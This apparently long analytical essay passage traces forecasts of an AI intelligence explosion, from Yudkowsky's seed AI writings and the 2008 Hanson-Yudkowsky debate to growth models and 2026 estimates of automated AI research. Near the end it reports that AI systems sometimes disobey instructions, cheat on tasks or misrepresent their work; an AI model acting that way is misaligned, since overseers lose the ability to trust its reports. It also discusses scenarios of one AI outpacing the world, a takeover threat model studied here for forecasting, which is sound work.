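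If such a pause is possible, the estimate of weeks or hours describes only how fast an AI could improve itself. An AI with the right goals might choose to wait and take much longer.

### The forecast dates

*On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes a 2001 forecast that the team's "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky called this only a guess and said it depended heavily on funding. He later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015 and he had widened it until a date outside the range seemed unlikely.

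Yudkowsky also set a target of 2010 in *The Plan to Singularity*, but he called it a probable deadline and "not the most likely date". AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives 2021 as the result of his 1996 calculation. Vinge's 1993 range, 2005 to 2030, extended later. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to those dates and still considered a Singularity the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe.

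By 2020 the Institute had not built a seed AI, and nobody else had built an AI that surpassed people in general. Nearly all of the error in Yudkowsky's forecast was in the time needed to build a general intelligence, so the failure is very little evidence about the speed of a takeoff. A forecast of 2008 for superhuman AI allowed about seven years to build the AI and a few weeks at most for the takeoff. If he had expected the takeoff to last two years, the date would have moved only to 2010, which was also within his range.

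The failed date does count against his belief that he knew how to build one. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he was very confident in the value of his technical work at the time, and that he may tend to overrate his own insights. The post describes its examples as cherry-picked, and Yudkowsky was only 21 in 2001. Still, the failed date should lower a reader's confidence in the claims he asserted without argument, including a takeoff in weeks or hours, because they rest on his judgement. It matters less for the arguments from mechanisms, which readers can check.

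His forecast for nanotechnology failed too. The same post quotes his guess, from 1999 or earlier, that it would arrive "no later than 2010". This failure is more relevant to the takeoff scenario, because he had argued that people already had most of the necessary equipment. The remaining work was evidently harder for people than he thought, though that doesn't show it would be hard for a superintelligence.

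The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* makes a more testable claim about speed. Yudkowsky wrote that in a hard takeoff, AIs near human level would exist "very briefly, if at all", and he included AIs that were better than people at some things and worse at others. Language models have fitted that description for several years. However, they cannot directly read and redesign the learned numbers that hold most of their ability, the way a seed AI was supposed to read and redesign its code. They therefore don't show how long a seed AI would stay near human level.

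## Later attempts to supply the missing argument, 2007 to 2026

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* appeared in print in 2007, five years after Yudkowsky wrote it. By then he no longer thought its theory was useful for building an AI, though he considered it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. On his website he called everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That includes all five main texts on seed AI.

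However, Yudkowsky kept the central forecast that a sufficiently capable AI would rewrite itself, get better at doing so and far surpass human ability. He also still argued that such an AI would protect its goals, now using Gandhi as the example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Yudkowsky's new research aim was a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying.

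The forecast was no longer tied to its original AI design, so it needed an argument that applied to self-improving AIs in general. Yudkowsky tried to supply one in 2008, when he and Hanson resumed their dispute from ten years earlier.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in an AI's ability.

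Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools by using them on one another and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build itself ever better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small team of AIs would be different.

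Yudkowsky answered that a computer mouse doesn't run off and write a better mouse. People still did most of the work on Engelbart's project, so each gain led to a smaller one. If every click of the mouse had raised the user's IQ by a point, he wrote, the outcome might have been different. He then described several ways in which steady effort can produce sudden gains:

- *Cascades.* One development opens the way to others of a different kind. Farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing.
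- *Cycles.* A process repeats, and its output becomes its next input.
- *Insights.* One piece of knowledge makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics.
- *Recursion.* An AI redesigns the methods it thinks with.

His example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and the reaction rate doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 the reaction would have died out. This *k* works like the ratio between successive gains in the earlier illustration with invented numbers, because a small difference in either can decide the outcome.

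Yudkowsky called the comparison inexact. One split atom is much like the next, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. It has to find a new one every time, as he had told Hanson in 1998.

### What recursion was supposed to add

Yudkowsky considered recursion the hardest part to argue for, because people have no experience of redesigning their own brains. He explained it by listing what makes ordinary engineering possible. Natural selection built the human brain, human brains developed science, science produced knowledge of how gravity and steel behave, and an engineer uses that knowledge to design a bridge. A better bridge does not improve the engineer's brain, so influence runs only one way.

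Suppose someone asks an AI for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses the old method, it can install the new one, and the last step in the chain then improves the first.

Yudkowsky tried to infer from history what would follow. Brains had improved at a steady or slightly rising rate under roughly constant pressure from natural selection. Human brains had then stayed much the same while human knowledge grew exponentially or faster. If the results of thinking also improved the thinker, he expected growth either to stop almost at once or to become extremely fast. Growth at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called a narrow "keyhole".

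He also had to explain why earlier programs that worked on themselves had not led to runaway improvement. An optimizing compiler must preserve what a program does, so it can't invent a better way to think. Even one that finds more optimizations when it runs faster soon reaches a limit. In his example, the first round lets it do 20 percent more in the same time. The second brings the total to 24 percent and the third to 24.8 percent, and the total never passes 25 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2.

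Eurisko was a harder case because it could modify even the rules that modified its rules. Yudkowsky wrote that this made it more recursive than people or natural selection. He thought it had stalled because it lacked insight and changed itself blindly or by simple procedures, so it could not find useful changes among the enormous number possible.

This is a plausible account of Eurisko, and it agrees with what Lenat reported about the program's mistakes. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can say that any program that stalls lacked insight. Yudkowsky did name a point by which he expected sustained self-improvement to begin, which was when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do and rewrite a standard AI textbook.

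He again described recursion with the equation he had used in 1998, in which growth depends on the level already reached, but now added that nobody could really solve such equations to describe a self-improving AI. He also quoted his 1996 question about what happens when computers do the research on computers, and said it now sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him.

Yudkowsky's keyhole argument has the same gap as his 1998 claim that self-improvement curves are either flat or sharp, because both leave out steady compound growth. Whether people could keep up with such growth depends on the growth rate, and he had no estimate of it.

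He cited human evolution as evidence that returns do not diminish. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, as it might have if better brains were getting much harder to find. Hanson said he did not yet understand this argument and asked whether any published work supported it. The observation is some evidence that good designs for minds do not run out just below the human level. But evolution worked through small random changes to genes over millions of years, while programmers and AIs search in other ways and could run into difficulties that evolution did not.

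### Untested theories and shared improvements

Hanson's most general objection was that new theories are easy to invent. He wanted people to test them on familiar subjects with plenty of data before applying them to something as remote as a self-improving AI. He preferred to rely on the economics of growth and innovation, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking ideas against data and against one another.

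Yudkowsky replied that the same data can fit several theories that disagree about the future. Moore's law, for example, might describe progress per year, per dollar invested or per hour of thought by researchers. The difference hardly mattered while the researchers were people thinking at the usual speed, but it would matter a great deal if they were programs running on the newest chips. The historical record could not show which description was right. This is a good argument against simply extending the past trend, but it doesn't justify any particular alternative forecast.

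Hanson addressed the keyhole more specifically by imagining a start-up whose founders examine many mathematical models of demand for their product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. The founders argue that the fast cases would bring in billions, so the company is a great investment even if the chance of such a case is only 0.1 percent. Hanson wrote that investors should not believe them, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many models predict it. Similarly, counting the possible growth curves for an AI does not give the probability of each. He added that in real economies dozens of things speed one another up, yet the total usually still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

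He thought historical trends suggested watching for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to a world economy that grew a hundred or a thousand times faster. He called "locality", the idea that one AI could leave everyone else behind, the real sticking point.

He distinguished an AI's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small pieces it has accumulated. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and developers can exchange it through shared standards, the whole industry improves together. One project could pull far ahead only if a few architectural insights were worth more than everything else and that project found several of them quickly.

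Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programs in 2008 shared almost nothing they had learned. He wrote that if two programs each see an apple for the first time and form a concept of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages. He argued that an AI would find it much easier to change its own code than to sell the change to an AI with another design. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on common standards, and that people who keep to their own standards tend to be left behind.

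### What Yudkowsky ruled out

Near the end, Hanson complained that there was little core argument to return to. He understood the claim to be that an AI would grow from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, with its capability increasing by some twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that programmers might need years to bring the AI to its critical point. From there, he said, it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterwards.

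Yudkowsky also wrote that his argument would be just as strong if the climb took two years. Elsewhere in the debate he still defined "fast" as weeks or hours, as he had in 2001, but his argument no longer depended on that figure. Hanson remarked that a two-year climb might give the world a year to notice the AI and destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

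The debate is most useful today for a list of courses that Yudkowsky said an AI's development should not take:

- A crudely built AI improves itself to the level of a very clever person and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that rarely modifies itself up to human level and then somewhat beyond it, and it goes on improving smoothly without an explosion.
- Many specialised AIs trade skills with one another and rise together as an economy.

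He accepted that progress could be slow in one case. Programmers with only partial understanding might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability if the AI could not handle self-modification and either already used huge amounts of hardware or gained little from adding more. He thought this unlikely and said that, if it happened, it would count somewhat against his view.

Language models have followed this last course fairly closely. Companies made them more capable each year by training new ones on more hardware, and the models did not rewrite themselves. They now outperform people at many tasks, so their development also increasingly resembles the second course on the list. It would stop resembling that course if the automation of AI research turned into the explosion he expected.

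### The 2013 paper

Neither man had a model that the other accepted. Five years later, in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that such a model would have to determine how much each round of improvement yields when an AI puts its gains back into improving itself. He called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and described three possible answers.

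| Answer | Reason someone might give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle (*k* below 1) | Each equal gain in performance takes many times as much work as the last | AIs are hardly worth their cost, and life goes on much as before |
| Combustion (*k* slightly above 1) | The world economy already reinvests its gains and grows exponentially | AIs gradually take over work, and growth speeds up over time |
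| Explosion (*k* far above 1) | People never had the chance to improve their own brains, and an AI would | One AI improves its software or acquires much more hardware, and soon leaves everyone behind |

In the first case, an AI that invests an amount of work *w* gets back only the logarithm of *w*. With the natural logarithm, an AI that starts with 1,000 units gains about 6.908. If it reinvests everything, its return rises to 6.915 and hardly changes after that, so the AI ends up less than 1 percent better than it began.

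Yudkowsky also returned to Fermi's reactor to distinguish the size of a gain from the time it takes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and Fermi's reaction took two minutes to double because it depended on them. With the same *k* from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, an improvement that requires a new chip factory resembles a delayed neutron, while an improvement to software can take effect almost immediately.

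He did not claim to know which answer was right. He wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI, and quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg on the "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. Formal work on rapid economic growth had left out minds that design smarter minds. As a next step, he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it. Twelve years after *Creating Friendly AI*, he stated the question much more clearly, but he still argued informally for his own answer.

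### A growth model with two numbers

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones introduced a model to explain why economic growth had not accelerated as the number of researchers rose. Later writers adapted it to AI software.

Let *A* be the level of the software, measured by how much a given set of computers can accomplish with it. Let *R* be the amount of research effort. The percentage rate at which *A* grows is then proportional to

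*R*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>−β</sup>

The number λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The number β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

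With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows. But suppose AIs do all the research, running on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in step with *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

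| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 71% | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 141% | 12, 17, 24, 34 |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years, as in the halving series of 1996. This model is better because it includes the difficulty that the series ignored. Hanson's objection that the best ideas come first is now expressed as a number, β, which researchers can try to estimate.

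The ratio *r* determines whether progress speeds up but not how sharply. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, *r* is 1.25 and each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, *r* is again 1.25, but each doubling takes 95 percent as long as the last. Ord (2026) uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, also pointed out that the model describes a growing number of researchers of the same ability. He called this a "labour explosion", not really an intelligence explosion. He regarded the model as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. The model does not cover what greater intelligence would add, which is the central question of the seed AI texts.

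### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate *r* from the history of software. When progress is steady, *r* equals the number of times software efficiency doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled. If efficiency doubled fifteen times while effort doubled ten times, *r* is 1.5.

A 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues found values of about 1.25 in fields such as computer vision and computer chess, according to *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

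In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They calculated that within about a year and a half of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as today. They assumed that *r* would stay at these levels and that nothing else would hold the research back.

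All these central estimates are above 1, but the data behind them are thin. No one has a detailed record of how good AI software was in each year, so researchers use an average growth rate and assume constant progress, which hides any slowdown or acceleration. They also have to decide whose research effort to count. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it lowers the growth in effort and raises *r*. In the example above, if effort had doubled only eight times instead of ten, *r* would be about 1.9 instead of 1.5.

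The researchers mostly say that the evidence is weak. Ho and Whitfill found it suggestive but highly uncertain and called for experiments to measure the returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the evidence inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

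Forecasts that build on such figures are even less certain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's work, calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers. In a published comment on that forecast, one reader objected that half the inputs to a key estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

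On the four grades used here, past growth in software efficiency is measured, at least roughly, while the acceleration after full automation is argued from a mechanism. The argument assumes that a relationship observed while people did the research will continue when AIs do it.

### Experiments need chips

The simple model includes only researchers. But AI researchers learn what works by training and testing models, which takes computing power. While researchers improved the software, their companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the past progress may have come from the added computing power.

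Suppose a laboratory's computers can run ten experiments a day, and every idea needs one experiment. A thousand AI researchers will then make no more progress than ten. But if good researchers can work out the answer from much smaller experiments, or choose better experiments, extra thought can partly replace extra chips. Economists call how easily one input can replace another the elasticity of substitution.

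In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title's question by fitting two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. They conclude that such an explosion is still possible if small experiments remain informative.

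Nobody knows which of these is true. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them and progress might continue to accelerate. This helps only if experiments grow more slowly than their efficiency improves.

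Chan and colleagues discuss other possible obstacles: AI companies may run short of data, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time. They found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would limit progress.

### A laboratory is not a seed AI

The growth model applies to any system in which AIs contribute to AI research. That includes today's AI companies, which work very differently from the program that Yudkowsky had in mind. In a laboratory, one round of improvement goes roughly as follows:

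1. People and the current model think of ways to train a better model.
2. The model writes code and tests some of these ideas on the company's chips.
3. People decide which changes to include in the next large training run.
4. The run produces a new model, which can take three months or more.
5. The company tests the new model and gives it to its researchers, who begin again.

A seed AI would find a better method, rewrite its own code and continue, with no one else involved. In a laboratory, the whole organisation does the improving, and each new model is a separate network that replaces the old one. The current model helps to change the training process rather than editing itself, and the company then runs that process again.

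Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term for an AI that rewrites its own thinking, and complained about people who applied it to humanity as a whole. Ord uses it for everything from laboratories where people do almost all the work to ones where AIs do all of it. By the definition used here, a laboratory qualifies if each better model helps to produce the next. Its progress does not meet Yudkowsky's definition of a hard takeoff while people still contribute significantly.

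Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and shows that it limits what the equations can predict. If an ability of 2 is squared every three months, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the ability is still finite on every date. It can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero. Even equal steps can then be enough. An AI that gained one point per round, with rounds of four months, two months, one month and so on, would in theory gain infinitely many points in eight months.

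Ord argues that very rapid growth would probably slow down once developers could not make the rounds any shorter, and he doesn't expect any real quantity to become infinite. A program that edited its own code might complete a round in minutes. A laboratory that has to train a large model from scratch cannot, though it can shorten the wait by training an existing model further. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided retraining by changing only the software around a fixed model, which also limited what it could improve.

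Laboratories also differ from a seed AI in how their gains spread, which was the main subject of Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky in 2008. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. This supports Hanson's view that improvements would spread between projects. But such a lead would matter more if progress accelerated. At ten times today's pace, four months would be worth more than three years of today's progress.

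### Has AI research sped up?

By 2026, researchers could look for this feedback inside AI companies, where AI was doing a large share of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its models completed 1 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. They noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

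AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up proportionally, because the tasks AI can't do still take as long as before. The pace of progress therefore has to be measured separately, and Chan and colleagues describe the companies' reporting of such indicators as incomplete and uneven.

Some of the companies' statements describe only how widely they use AI. Chan and colleagues quote two from the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI said that practically all parts of the company used AI assistance. Google said that its staff used AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas.

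According to Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. That is a very fast change in who writes the code, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model arrives.

Chan and colleagues also list weaknesses that still require people to step in. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and they can't complete some tasks. Systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make real work more productive.

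A doubling in a company's rate of progress would not establish that *r* is greater than 1. AI assistance could double the pace of research, which could then level off or fall as ideas became harder to find. To distinguish this from the start of an explosion, researchers need to know whether each further improvement in the models shortens the time to the next.

Chan and colleagues concluded in September that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it. To improve the estimates of *r*, they want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. They recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures, because much of the relevant information exists only inside the companies.
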